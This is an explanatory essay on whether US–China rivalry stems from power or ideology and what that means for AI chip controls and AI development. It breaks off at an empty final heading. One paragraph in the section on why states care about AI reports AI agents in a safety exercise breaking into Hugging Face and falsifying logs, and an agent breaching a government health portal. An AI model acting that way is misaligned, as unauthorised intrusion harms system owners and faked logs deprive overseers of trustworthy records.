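# Is rivalry between China and the West inevitable whatever their ideologies, and what does it do to AI development?

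## What the question asks, and the background to it

The United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) models, and their governments treat each other as rivals in trade, technology and military power. Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of the advanced computer chips needed for such models. Scholars disagree about what causes the rivalry. Some attribute it to the two countries' power, some to the differences between a liberal democracy and a one-party state, and others to government decisions that could have been different.

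A thought experiment shows how these views differ. Suppose China became a democracy tomorrow but kept the same population, economy and armed forces. Would the United States still restrict its access to advanced chips? Anyone who thinks rivalry follows from power should say yes, since a democratic China could put the chips to military use just as easily. Anyone who blames the regime should expect the restrictions to loosen, though perhaps not at once. Someone who thinks rivalry depends mainly on the choices each side makes would say the answer depends on who governs each country and what the two sides had already done to each other.

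Many answers combine power and ideology. In his National Interest essay *Hegemony with Chinese Characteristics*, the American political scientist Aaron Friedberg traces the rivalry both to the shifting structure of the international system and to the two countries' very different regimes. He denies that misperceptions or mistaken policies are enough to explain it. He writes that in a democratic China, leaders preoccupied with prestige and score settling would have to compete with others who stress stability and cooperation. "The West" in this debate is chiefly the United States, which writes the main chip rules and is the only Western country with power comparable to China's.

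### Three claims, and two senses of "inevitable"

People who call the AI contest inevitable often conflate three claims that each need their own support: that rivalry between the two countries was bound to arise, that it had to become a contest over AI, and that such a contest makes restraint impossible.

Rival countries can compete in some areas and cooperate in others. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before 1914 but kept trading with each other. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump wanted China to do more for American farmers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In the same article, George Chen, a consultant in the city for a business summit, thought farm trade would be fairly easy to advance compared with AI and chip controls. Anyone who argues that rivalry had to become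 a contest over AI therefore has to show how AI differs from areas like farm trade.

Whether rivals can exercise restraint is a separate question from whether their rivalry is inevitable. Restraint can mean a treaty, a decision by one side to go slower, or just an arrangement to warn each other when something goes wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972 and remained rivals for nearly two decades afterwards. Such bargains may be much harder to reach over AI, for example if governments cannot check what a rival is building, but that difficulty would come from the nature of AI and not from rivalry alone. A rivalry may also be very hard to stop today even if wiser decisions could have prevented it twenty years ago.

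"Inevitable" has two senses as well. In the strict sense, the two governments would have ended up as rivals whatever policies they had tried. In the weaker sense, there is a strong tendency towards rivalry, but policy can delay it, make it milder or keep it out of certain fields.

Writers move between the two senses. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argues that great powers seek regional dominance because it is the surest way to survive. In *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, he uses the strict sense when he writes that no amount of goodwill can ease the security competition that sets in when an aspiring hegemon (a state that could dominate its region) appears in Europe or Asia. But he then calls social science theories rather crude instruments, concedes that every theory faces cases that contradict it, and hopes that China will prove him wrong. His critics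 tend to hold him to the strict version. Kirshner (2023), in *Addressing the China Challenge*, calls the theory so deterministic that "it would make a physicist blush". Zbigniew Brzezinski, once President Carter's national security adviser, rejected both senses when he debated China's rise with Mearsheimer in *Clash of the Titans* (Brzezinski and Mearsheimer, 2005), writing that conflict was "not inevitable or even likely". But he was writing about conflict, and two states can be rivals for decades without a war.

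The two senses of "inevitable" require different evidence. One clear case of a rising power and a leading power that never became rivals would disprove the strict claim. The weaker claim allows exceptions, so testing it means examining how often rivalry followed, how bad it got, and what governments did where it stayed mild.

### The basic concepts

In international relations, *anarchy* means that no authority above states can protect them or enforce agreements between them. If Beijing broke its current trade truce with Washington, no court or police force could make it comply. All realists (scholars who put power and survival at the centre of world politics) begin from the consequence Kirshner describes, that countries must look after their own survival because nobody else will, and so have to watch the military strength of others.

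An explanation is *structural* if it derives what states do from anarchy and the distribution of power, and leaves out regimes and leaders. Kenneth Waltz, the founder of structural realism, reasoned that states have cycled between war and peace through every change of ruler and form of government, so the cause must be something that stayed constant. MIT's teaching notes *Realism, Liberalism, and the Rise of China* (2025) use the usual comparison of states to billiard balls, which come in different colours but roll the same way. Liberal theorists of international relations reply that states want different things and behave differently as a result.

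In a *security dilemma*, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another less safe, so both arm. A government that doubles its navy to protect its own trade gives its neighbours reason to fear a blockade and to build ships themselves. The political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted this "spiral" model with a "deterrence" model, in which some states are bent on expansion and only firm opposition stops them. Reassurance calms a spiral but emboldens an aggressor, and toughness has the opposite effects. The MIT notes give the First World War as the standard example of a spiral and the Second as a failure of deterrence. A government that does not know its rival's intentions cannot tell whether it is in a spiral or facing an aggressor.

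*Relative gains* are what a state gains compared with its rival. If a trade deal made the American economy 1 per cent larger and the Chinese economy 3 per cent larger, both countries would be richer, but the American economy would be smaller relative to China's. How much this matters depends on the goods involved. Even Mearsheimer, in MIT's summary of his argument, accepts that states may cooperate for mutual benefit where their survival is not at stake, as in ordinary trade. Much of the dispute about AI is over whether governments should treat it like ordinary trade or as a matter of survival.

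A *power transition* is a period in which a rising state approaches or overtakes the leading one in power, as Germany approached Britain before 1914. A. F. K. Organski, who put forward the theory in 1958, held that war becomes more likely as the two states approach equal power, provided the rising state is dissatisfied with the existing order. A satisfied state has little reason to overturn it. Graham Allison of Harvard has popularised the idea under the name "Thucydides Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power and the alarm it caused in Sparta.

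The *democratic peace* is the finding that established democracies have rarely or never fought wars against each other. France and Germany fought three wars between 1870 and 1945, and none since West Germany became a democracy in 1949. The finding does not show whether democracies withhold technology from each other, so the United States might be at peace with a democratic China and still deny it AI chips.

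### Why states care about AI, and about chips

Both governments see AI as a strategic advantage, as the US-funded broadcaster VOA reports. Part of the reason is economic. Machines that do work that now needs people would raise output, and a richer state can afford more of everything, including armed forces. For this reason, realists call wealth and population "potential power" and distinguish them from a state's current military strength.

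AI also has direct military uses, such as steering drones, picking out targets in images and breaking into computer networks. In an accident during a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents, built with models from the American company OpenAI, tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA cites both cases to explain why Washington and Beijing also want a way to warn each other, because an autonomous system could cause a crisis that neither government intended.

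An early lead might also compound. AI systems can help to design and program their successors. If they came to do most of that work, a country a few months ahead could improve its systems faster than its rival and pull further away, which could be disastrous for the rival. This prospect matters most to people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans, or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. But leads can also erode, because ideas spread and competitors learn from each other's products, and in that case second place is tolerable. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the United States is ahead and China is close enough to believe that it can catch up.

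The term "super intelligence" has become confusing. After the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). American official documents now use it for advanced AI in general, including systems that are not superhuman.

Chips matter to this rivalry because AI takes an enormous amount of calculation. Developers *train* a model by passing huge quantities of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers a little at a time. Running the finished model for users is called *inference*. Both require large numbers of specialised processors working together, so the supply of computing power limits how big a model a company can train and how many people or agents can use it at once. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China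 advances domestic alternatives* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, the telecom analyst Xiang Ligang says the gap between the best American and Chinese models could last for quite some time, and points to the high cost of large training clusters. He says China's own chipmakers are still held back by the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

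A government can stop chips at the border far more easily than ideas, but border controls do not prevent a Chinese company from using chips it does not own. The company can rent time on processors in a data centre in a third country, which lawyers call remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this practice as unsettled in US law until November 2026. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) gives the official reason for the restrictions, which apply to countries under a US arms embargo because advanced chips could aid their armed forces. Those countries include China, Russia and Cuba, so we cannot tell from a country's inclusion whether the US government fears its strength or dislikes its government.

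### US–China relations from 1972 to December 2026

For most of the three decades after the Communist Party took power in 1949, the United States saw China as an ideological and military adversary (Haenle, 2019). President Nixon began the opening to China with his visit in 1972, when both countries feared the Soviet Union more than they feared each other. They established full diplomatic relations in 1979.

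China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. Many in the West expected membership to make it a freer society with less state control of the economy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Contentious U.S.-China Trade Relationship* reports that these reforms did not happen. In *Inevitable Rivalry*, Mearsheimer complains that both Democratic and Republican administrations helped China grow richer, believing it would become a peace-loving democracy.

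American policy toward China hardened in 2017 and 2018. The first Trump administration named China a strategic competitor in its National Security Strategy of December 2017 and began a trade war the next year. President Biden kept many of Trump's policies and greatly expanded the export controls on semiconductors. After returning to office in 2025, Trump raised tariffs again, and China restricted exports of rare earths, minerals that manufacturers need for most modern technology. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed on a one-year truce. Liang (2025), in *Pacific Dialogue*, a review of the year in a Chinese state magazine, describes a spring trade war that gave way to a "fragile, phased balance" by December.

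Washington then relaxed its chip policy for a time. In December 2025 it allowed the American company Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chip to China. By the end of May 2026 it had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to congressional figures in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and in Washington in September. Their agreements included a framework for cutting tariffs on US$30 billion of goods, a dialogue on AI risks, and an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027.

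In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over an affair with a woman who US intelligence believes spied for China. Beijing denies that she did. On 15 November the Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Four days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem while both of them were in charge. Xi called for joint efforts to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that the summit would not change America's basic decision to compete with China.

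China at first held back from retaliating over the chip rule and extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, as The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reported on 25 November. Within days the United States announced new 20 per cent tariffs on Chinese goods, in line with the two governments' earlier agreement. On 30 November it warned American firms of a "significant deterioration" in China's business environment, and the same day China announced plans to restrict exports of humanoid robots on national security grounds. Martin's *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains* reports all three moves. In early December Congress was looking into concerns that China had gained access to Nvidia's most advanced chips, and Trump was preparing to host Xi at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.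 The truce had about five weeks left.

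## The view that rivalry follows from power

Offensive realism, Mearsheimer's theory of great powers, explains the rivalry without reference to Trump or Xi. He summarises it in *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, the closing chapter of the 2014 edition of his book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*. The theory rests on five assumptions:

- No authority stands above states and protects them (anarchy).
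- All states have some capacity to attack others, though some have far more than others.
- No state can be certain of another's intentions, least of all its future ones, since nobody knows who will govern a country in five or ten years.
- Survival is every state's most important goal. It includes a government's freedom to make its own policy as well as the safety of its territory.
- States are rational, in the sense that they are reasonably good at finding strategies that help them survive.

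States can become rivals even if none of them is aggressive. A government that has an armed neighbour, cannot read its plans and has nobody to call for help will fear it, even if the chance of an attack is small. It can do little about the neighbour's intentions, so it builds up its own strength. The stronger it is compared with everyone nearby, the less it has to fear. No country in the Western Hemisphere would dare attack the United States, for example.

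Mearsheimer thinks no state can rule the world, though this reasoning would otherwise lead every great power to try. No state can easily conquer a distant great power across the Pacific, and nationalism makes hostile populations very hard to govern. The most a state can achieve is *regional hegemony*, meaning dominance over its own part of the world. The United States achieved it around 1900, after expanding across the continent and pushing the European powers out of the Americas. To do the same in Asia, China would need enough power to limit what its neighbours do and to make American forces leave. It is already huge and would not need to conquer them. The Quincy Institute's *Stop Worrying About Chinese Hegemony in Asia* describes a similar view among American officials, who worry that Beijing will gradually persuade its neighbours to accept Chinese primacy.

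Mearsheimer argues that the United States has reason to oppose Chinese dominance of Asia, even with an ocean in between, because a state with no rivals near home is free to interfere in other regions. Washington can keep troops in Asia partly because it faces no serious threat from Canada or Mexico. A China that dominated Asia would have the same freedom and might station forces in Latin America, as the Soviet Union did in Cuba. The United States is therefore safer if Asia contains several great powers that have to watch each other. In his account, it acted on this logic in the twentieth century against imperial Germany, imperial Japan, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union.

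That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because none of the four was a liberal democracy. Someone who thinks the United States opposes powerful autocracies would have predicted the same four contests. To separate the two explanations, we would need a case of a democracy on the verge of dominating Europe or Asia, and the list does not contain one. Mearsheimer (2021) writes in *The Inevitable Rivalry* that the competition for power "would motivate [China's] leaders even if it were a democracy", but he derives this claim from the theory rather than from the record.

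### China's size, then and now

Mearsheimer compares China's potential power with the Soviet Union's. At its peak in the mid-1970s, the Soviet Union had slightly more people than the United States and was almost 60 per cent as wealthy. In 2021, China had four times as many people as the United States and was about 70 per cent as wealthy.

For 2050 he uses a projection that China will have 3.7 times as many people as the United States, and he considers two levels of income per head. If the average Chinese income reaches half the American one, roughly South Korea's position when he wrote, China would be 1.8 times as wealthy as the United States. If it reaches three-fifths, roughly Japan's position, he gives 2.3 times, although 3.7 multiplied by 0.6 is closer to 2.2.

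China has since slipped on this measure. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put its economy at about $20.9 trillion in 2026 at market exchange rates, about 65 per cent of America's $32.38 trillion, according to Zee News' *China is not catching up with America, It is falling further behind* (2026). China's share of world output peaked at 18.5 per cent in 2021, the year of Mearsheimer's article, and Statistics Times' *China GDP* (2026) now puts it at 16.6 per cent.

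Part of the decline comes from prices. SteelOrbis' *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent in 2026* (2026) reports that the Chinese economy grew by 5 per cent in 2025 with no inflation, while American prices rose by 2.7 per cent. Higher prices make an economy look larger in dollars even if it produces no more. Purchasing power parity corrects for this by valuing both countries' output at one set of prices. By that method, China's economy is already about a third larger than America's, at $41.2 trillion against $30.8 trillion, according to DCReport's *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead*. Market rates better reflect what a country can buy abroad, such as foreign chips, while purchasing power parity better reflects what it can make and staff at home, such as warships.

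Mearsheimer's 2050 scenarios look very different at market exchange rates than at purchasing power parity. He wrote when China was growing by around 5 per cent a year. The IMF now expects 4 per cent in 2027, against 2.3 per cent for the United States. If that difference lasted until 2050 and relative prices stayed the same, China's economy would be about as large as the American one at market rates and about twice as large at purchasing power parity. This may overstate China's growth, since its working-age population has begun to shrink. But the theory does not depend on either scenario coming true. The Soviet economy never got much beyond 60 per cent of the size of the American one, and the Cold War still lasted four decades.

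### Rivalry without a crusade

The American strategist Elbridge Colby and the geopolitical writer Robert Kaplan also trace the rivalry to power, but they worry more about how Americans understand it. In *The Ideology Delusion* (2020), they argue that China's economy, population and territory would alarm Washington even if China were a democracy. Their explanation is more commercial than Mearsheimer's. They think China probably wants a trading area in Asia that favours its own companies. American firms shut out of the world's largest market would fall behind, and Beijing could then use its economic weight to coerce the United States. A democracy could want such a trading area too, since liberal Britain and republican France both ran empires with preferential trade.

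If China's regime is not the cause of the rivalry, changing the regime would not end it. Colby and Kaplan think the United States can live with a China under Communist rule as long as it respects the interests of America and its allies. Trying to transform China, they argue, would give its leaders reason to take catastrophic risks to avoid defeat. It would also put off countries that Washington needs in Southeast Asia, where Vietnam is a one-party state and no country is a model democracy. Colby and Kaplan recommend the "middle way" of President Eisenhower, who took a tough line on the Soviet Union but chose his confrontations carefully. They still want the United States to stand up for human rights, but not to take responsibility for making China free.

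Colby and Kaplan's best evidence is from 1972, when Nixon negotiated with Mao in the middle of the Cultural Revolution. The Lowy Institute's *America and the Rules-based order* also argues that despotism cannot be what makes China a threat now, because China was despotic when the two countries cooperated. This shows that a hostile ideology is not enough to produce rivalry, but ideology could still have an effect, which a shared fear of the Soviet Union may have outweighed. Colby and Kaplan's other example is Russia, which gave up communism and still became an adversary again. But Russia's democracy also failed, so people who think rivalry depends on regime type can cite the same case.

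This advice is in tension with Mearsheimer's theory. A stable relationship with a China that "respects" American interests requires some confidence that China will still respect them when it is stronger, and Mearsheimer assumes that no government can have that confidence. Colby and Kaplan can answer that a coalition of Asian states would leave China worse off if it broke its word, in which case the settlement depends on the balance of power and trust matters less. They also concede that Beijing thinks in substantially ideological terms. If Chinese leaders believe that Washington wants to overthrow them, an American decision to pursue limited aims helps only if they notice it and believe it.

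### What a democratic China would still want

Andrew Nathan, a specialist on Chinese politics at Columbia University, argues in *Andrew Nathan Responds* that democratic rulers in Beijing would keep most of the present government's aims. He was replying to Friedberg, who expects a democratic China to be easier to live with. Nathan thinks they would hold on to Tibet and Xinjiang and assert authority over Taiwan, because these territories matter to China's defence. They would also press claims in the East and South China Seas and build a navy to protect trade routes. They might be harder to deal with in some respects, since they would have to answer to a nationalistic public.

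Yet Nathan thinks relations with the United States would improve if China became a democracy. Any government counts its own survival among its security needs, and China's leaders believe that the United States wants to end one-party rule. A democratic China would no longer face that threat. Disputes over Taiwan or the naval balance might then be easier to handle, although China's interests in them would be the same.

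Nathan therefore supports only part of the claim that rivalry with China would exist "even if it were a democracy". He thinks the two countries would still disagree about much the same things, but each would have less reason to fear the other. If he is right, a democratic China might still face some restrictions on chips, but it would probably find them easier to negotiate.

### Does fear require dominance?

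Kenneth Waltz began from similar premises and came to a milder conclusion, which scholars call *defensive realism*. He argued that states in anarchy want above all to keep the position they have. A state that seeks dominance frightens others into allying against it and may end up less safe. A sensible state therefore seeks only enough power to protect itself.

Mearsheimer's own history suggests some reason for China not to seek dominance in Asia. He counts six great powers in modern times that tried to dominate their regions. Napoleonic France, imperial Germany, imperial Japan, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union all failed. Only the United States succeeded, and its neighbours were much weaker. China borders Russia and India and has Japan nearby, and he expects all three to join an American-led coalition against it. If states are as rational as he assumes, the five failures should make Chinese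 leaders hesitate.

He can reply that China might become far stronger, relative to its rivals, than any of the five were. Economic projections matter here because a China twice as wealthy as the United States might reasonably expect to succeed, while one of equal wealth, facing a coalition, would be taking a gamble that has usually gone badly.

Nuclear weapons raise a similar difficulty. Mearsheimer rules out a preventive American war because China could retaliate with nuclear weapons. But a country that nobody can safely invade already has much of the security that dominance is meant to provide. Mearsheimer can reply that he defines survival broadly, and that nuclear weapons do not stop another state from blockading oil shipments or cutting off chips. But if survival includes access to oil and chips, it is less obvious that it must override everything else.

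The American side of the argument has the same problem. *The Essence of the Strategic Competition*, an article in the US defence journal PRISM, argues that neither a Chinese seizure of Taiwan nor Chinese military dominance of Southeast Asia would threaten the existence of the United States. It still calls a seizure of Taiwan a tragedy and a crime, and says Washington should support those who resist Chinese dominance in Southeast Asia. If the article is right about the threat, the United States opposes China for the sake of trade, allies and influence, and a government can weigh those against the drawbacks of pursuing them.

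Defensive realism still predicts some rivalry, in which the two strongest states would watch each other closely and match each other's weapons. Anarchy alone seems to imply about this much rivalry. To predict a contest for dominance, Mearsheimer must also assume that dominance is attainable and safer than stopping short of it. Whether that is true depends on geography, weapons and the number of strong neighbours.

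### Nationalism in a structural theory

A structural explanation is supposed to leave out what particular nations believe, but Mearsheimer relies partly on Chinese nationalism to explain why this rivalry is more likely to turn violent than the Cold War was. Since the early 1990s, he writes, Chinese nationalism has focused on a "century of national humiliation" that began with the First Opium War, when foreign powers preyed on a weak China. He thinks this nationalism makes Taiwan more dangerous than Berlin was, because the Chinese feel an attachment to the island that the Soviets never felt for the city.

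The 2014 chapter goes further into domestic politics. Communism lost much of its legitimacy after the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, and China's leaders came to rely on nationalism to keep public support. That makes nationalism partly a result of how the Communist Party governs, but the theory was meant to explain rivalry without relying on causes of this kind.

Mearsheimer's partial defence is that security competition itself breeds hatred of the rival nation, so nationalism would be a result of the rivalry that then makes it worse. He also points out that many Chinese citizens hold nationalist views without any prompting from the state, and those views would outlast the Party. These points support the claim that a democratic China would be a rival, but they give less support to the claim that power alone explains how dangerous the rivalry is. On his own account, two countries with the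 same economies and armies, but without the memory of humiliation or the claim to Taiwan, would be less likely to fight.

### What would count against the theory

Some of Mearsheimer's predictions in the 2014 chapter have held up well. He expected the United States to restrict exports with military uses, on the model of CoCom, the committee through which Western countries kept sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc, and controls on advanced chips followed eight years later. But he also expected Russia to join the coalition against China, and it has moved closer to Beijing instead. If Western policy pushed Russia away, then policy can determine which side a great power takes.

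American policy after the Cold War is harder for Mearsheimer's theory to explain. By his logic, Washington should have started to slow China's growth in the early 1990s. Four administrations instead helped China grow because of their liberal ideas, and he knows of no comparable example of a great power helping a rival to rise. But if ideas could override the balance of power in the world's strongest state for a quarter of a century, that balance does not dictate policy in the way the theory suggests. Mearsheimer can reply that it did shape policy eventually, since Trump turned to containment in 2017 and Biden kept it up. This history supports a strong tendency towards rivalry, but it doesn't let us predict when rivalry will begin.

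He also argues that the cold war became inevitable only "once China grew wealthy". Had the United States limited trade, investment and technology in the 1990s, he argues, China would have become a great power much later and would have been too weak to seek dominance in Asia. On this view, rivalry follows from China's power, and American choices partly determined how much power China has today.

Several things could still prove him wrong. China might become a democracy while keeping its power, and the United States might respond by lifting its technology controls. The two countries might cooperate for decades while China kept growing. Or China might become strong enough to push American forces out of Asia and decide not to try. The last would take a long time to observe, because his forecast is about a China much stronger than today's, and until then he can attribute any Chinese restraint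 to weakness.

A more immediate test is whether American policy follows Chinese power. China's economy shrank relative to America's at market exchange rates after 2021, yet Washington introduced its main chip controls starting in 2022. This fits poorly with a theory based on relative wealth, though a defender could argue that purchasing power or progress in technology is a better measure of China's power.

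### What the theory implies for AI

An offensive realist would judge chip sales by which country gains more, since AI could add to both wealth and military strength. On this view, Washington should try to deny China advanced AI technology whatever kind of government China has. It should also restrict chip sales to a democratic India if India grew powerful enough to dominate its region, and should care much less about sales to a small dictatorship. Someone who attributes the rivalry to regimes would expect Washington to worry more about the dictatorship than about India.

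AI might also change what counts as potential power. Mearsheimer's forecast relies heavily on China's much larger population. If machines came to do much of the work people now do, computing power would matter more and the number of workers less. An American lead in chips could then cancel out China's greatest advantage, so the United States would be more tempted to withhold chips than most other technologies. China would have equally good reason to build its own chips and to withhold what the United States needs from it, such as rare earths.

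A government that wants to deny a rival trade or technology may be unable to if the rival can find or make a substitute. In 2014 Mearsheimer thought the United States could not slow China's growth without hurting itself, because European countries would take over the trade it gave up. Britain had faced the same choice over Germany before 1914 and kept trading. In a later article, Mearsheimer argues that technology controls would have worked especially well in the 1990s, when Chinese companies mostly copied Western products. The theory therefore gives Washington a reason to withhold chips only while China cannot get equivalent ones elsewhere.

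That may be why Washington relaxed its chip policy in December 2025. But it might also have done so because it feared China less. Unless people using the theory say beforehand which chip sales it rules out, it will fit every decision Washington makes.

The theory leaves some room for restraint. Mearsheimer recommends rules for conducting the rivalry, such as agreements to avoid incidents at sea, because they reduce the risk of an accidental war without weakening either side. A channel for warning each other about AI accidents would work the same way. A joint slowdown in AI development would be much harder, because China would object to one that preserved an American lead, the United States would object to one that let China catch up, and each would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

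Colby and Kaplan's advice would help somewhat with this. The United States could restrict chips to stop China from dominating Asia, while making clear that it was not trying to bring down the Communist Party. Chinese leaders who believed this would have less to fear from coming second in AI than if they expected the winner to overthrow them.

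## The view that rivalry follows from regimes and ideas

In an essay in The National Interest, Aaron Friedberg doubts that Chinese leaders would believe an American promise not to overthrow the Communist Party. He argues that they feel threatened because the United States is a powerful democracy, which it would remain even if it never criticised China again. He thinks ideology matters at least as much as power in relations between states.

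People who hold this view cite one or more of three mechanisms. A one-party government may fear a democracy's influence on its own citizens. A democracy may distrust a government that hides its plans and represses its people. Either side may fear that the other's norms of speech, surveillance and government will spread, especially if the other leads in AI. Each could produce some rivalry by itself. For example, if the Chinese Communist Party stopped worrying about dissent, Americans might still distrust its secrecy.

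### The Party's fear for its own rule

Friedberg writes that China's leaders want above all to keep the Party in power. If it lost power, they could lose their privileges and perhaps their lives. He also thinks they sincerely believe that the Party rescued China from foreign domination and that only the Party can save it from chaos.

These beliefs give them foreign-policy aims that an elected government might not have. Democratic neighbours could spread liberal ideas into China, so the Party prefers compliant, like-minded ones. Deference from abroad supports its claim to have restored China's greatness. A public humiliation could endanger its rule, so it is harder for the Party to back down in a crisis. Friedberg also thinks Beijing helps governments such as Iran's to survive partly because their fall might encourage Washington to try to topple the Party too. That help makes Washington more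 suspicious.

In *Great-Power Competition Can't Be Won on Interests Alone* (2021), the American foreign policy scholars Hal Brands and Zack Cooper argue that Chinese leaders are wrong to believe Washington is actively trying to topple the Party, but right that American officials will never see one-party rule as fully legitimate. In 2005 Robert Zoellick, then a senior US diplomat, invited China to become a "responsible stakeholder" in the international order. Even in that friendly speech, he said China needed a peaceful political transition.

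Friendly policies may therefore do little to reassure the Party. An American programme to help China develop its legal system looks generous to officials in Washington, but a Party official may see it as a step towards courts that the Party does not control. The Strategist's *The 'regime security dilemma' in US–China relations* describes how Americans thought of engagement as cooperation, while Beijing saw it as a Trojan horse from the start.

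The best-known primary evidence for this fear is a Party communiqué known as "Document No. 9". The Party's General Office sent it to officials on 22 April 2013, and a Chinese-language magazine in the United States published the leaked text that September. ChinaFile's *Document 9* (2013) is a full translation. The drafters list seven "false ideological trends": constitutional democracy, universal values, civil society, free-market economics, Western ideas of journalism, critical accounts of the Party's history, and doubts about whether China's reforms are socialist. They accuse "Western anti-China forces" of spreading such ideas through embassies, media and non-governmental organisations, and predict that these forces will keep up the pressure for as long as the Party rules. An official who believed this would expect the hostility to continue whatever the United States conceded.

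The document is weaker evidence about foreign policy than about domestic control. Most of its instructions concern Party discipline, the media and the internet, and blaming foreigners is a convenient way to discredit critics at home. Some of the critics it attacks complain that market reform has gone too far, which is not a position the United States promotes. Yang Tianshi, a senior scholar and government adviser, objected that the drafters had mistakenly attributed people's legitimate calls for reform to hostile forces, as Boehler reported in *Party's attempt to crack whip comes under fire*.

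In 2013, ChinaFile's editors did not know whether Document 9 expressed the view of the whole leadership or of one faction, although its drafters claim that the central leadership approved it. Later events suggest that it was the view of the whole leadership. In *Document 9, 10 Years Later* (2023), ChinaFile found that it contained many of the main themes of Xi's rule, including tighter control of the media and hostility to independent civic groups.

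The Party expressed its fear of American ideas in a communiqué in April 2013, five years before the trade war and nine before the main chip controls, so the fear cannot have been a reaction to either. Brands and Cooper quote an even earlier Chinese military document, from 1993, which gives ideological differences as one reason why relations with the United States could never fundamentally improve. The Lowy Institute's *China and the Rules-based order* stresses that the threats in Party directives are ideas such as independent courts, and not American nuclear weapons or the US–Japan alliance. This is less informative than the date, because a communiqué on ideology would not be expected to discuss missiles.

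### Why democracies distrust secretive governments

Liberal states, in turn, distrust governments that rule without popular consent. Friedberg draws on the political theorist Michael Doyle, who observed that liberal states see such governments as permanent aggressors against their own people. Citizens of a democracy therefore find it easy to believe that such a government would treat foreigners no better.

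Secrecy makes this worse, because a foreign analyst can learn far less about China's military plans than about America's, which can be studied through public budgets and the arguments over them. Friedberg expects that if Beijing suddenly published detailed figures, American analysts would search them for deception. Secrecy also makes it easier to attack without warning, as China did in the Korean War in 1950 and against India in 1962. He thinks American military planners would worry much less about a sudden strike from a democratic China.

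This changes Mearsheimer's assumption that no state can be certain of another's intentions, since a state may be more certain about some governments than others. If openness reduces fear, then regime type affects how intense a rivalry becomes, even under anarchy. Mearsheimer would answer that an open debate reveals only what a government wants today, and its successor may want something else. That is true, but outsiders would probably see the change coming in an open society.

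Taiwan partly tests this view, because its regime changed while its location and its importance to Beijing did not. It was a dictatorship in the 1970s. American support for it deepened as it became a democracy in the 1990s, even though cutting the last ties would have removed a major source of friction with China. Friedberg concludes that ideology was the reason. But the Soviet Union had also collapsed, so Washington no longer needed China's help against it and had less reason to avoid annoying Beijing.

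American policy towards Germany raises the same problem. According to a Hudson Institute history of American rivalries, President Wilson saw Germany as a threat because of its government, not its size. American officials supported Germany's recovery in the 1920s, when it was a democracy, and after 1945 they backed West Germany's return to normal standing more than their European allies did. But Germany was also much weaker in both periods than before its defeats, and after 1945 the United States wanted its help against the Soviet Union. These cases fit the claim that regimes matter, but power could also explain them.

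### What a democratic China would change

Friedberg argues that the United States could, in the long run, learn to live with a democratic China as the leading power in East Asia, much as Britain came to accept American dominance of the Western Hemisphere. Mearsheimer thinks Chinese dominance would itself be the threat, whoever governed in Beijing. Friedberg thinks a democratic China's dominance would be milder. It would still want a leading role in its region and perhaps a veto over developments that harmed its interests, but its leaders would not need to subordinate other countries to win approval at home and would have no reason to fear democratic neighbours. He expects a democratic China to settle border disputes with Japan and India more easily, and thinks Taiwan might even accept some form of federation with it.

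Friedberg admits that China's transition to democracy could be dangerous. He quotes Fei-Ling Wang, a political scientist who fears that a new democratic government, no longer worried about its survival and under pressure from nationalist voters, might be more aggressive over Taiwan and the South China Sea. Bruce Gilley, another scholar he cites, expects relations to settle after perhaps a decade. So if China became a democracy, the United States might have good reason to keep its chip controls at first, even if Friedberg is right about the eventual outcome.

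The Romanian analyst Andrei Lungu argues that many of the disputes between China and the United States would not have arisen if China had been a democracy. This is plausible for the many quarrels of the 1990s over dissidents, prison labour, religious freedom and Tibet, which were largely about how the Party governs. It is less plausible for Taiwan or the South China Sea, where Nathan expects a democratic government to keep China's claims. A democratic China might therefore have far fewer disputes with the United States but still have the ones most likely to cause a war.

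Matthew Kroenig, an American security scholar, thinks that setting power against ideology "makes for good debate" but that both matter, according to the Atlantic Council's *Great-power competition with China is about both ideology and power* (2020). That is probably right, but it predicts little without an account of how the two combine. Perhaps power determines which countries the United States needs to worry about, and regime type determines how much. Washington would then fear a powerful autocracy most and watch a powerful democracy without treating it as an enemy.

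### Does ideology follow strategy?

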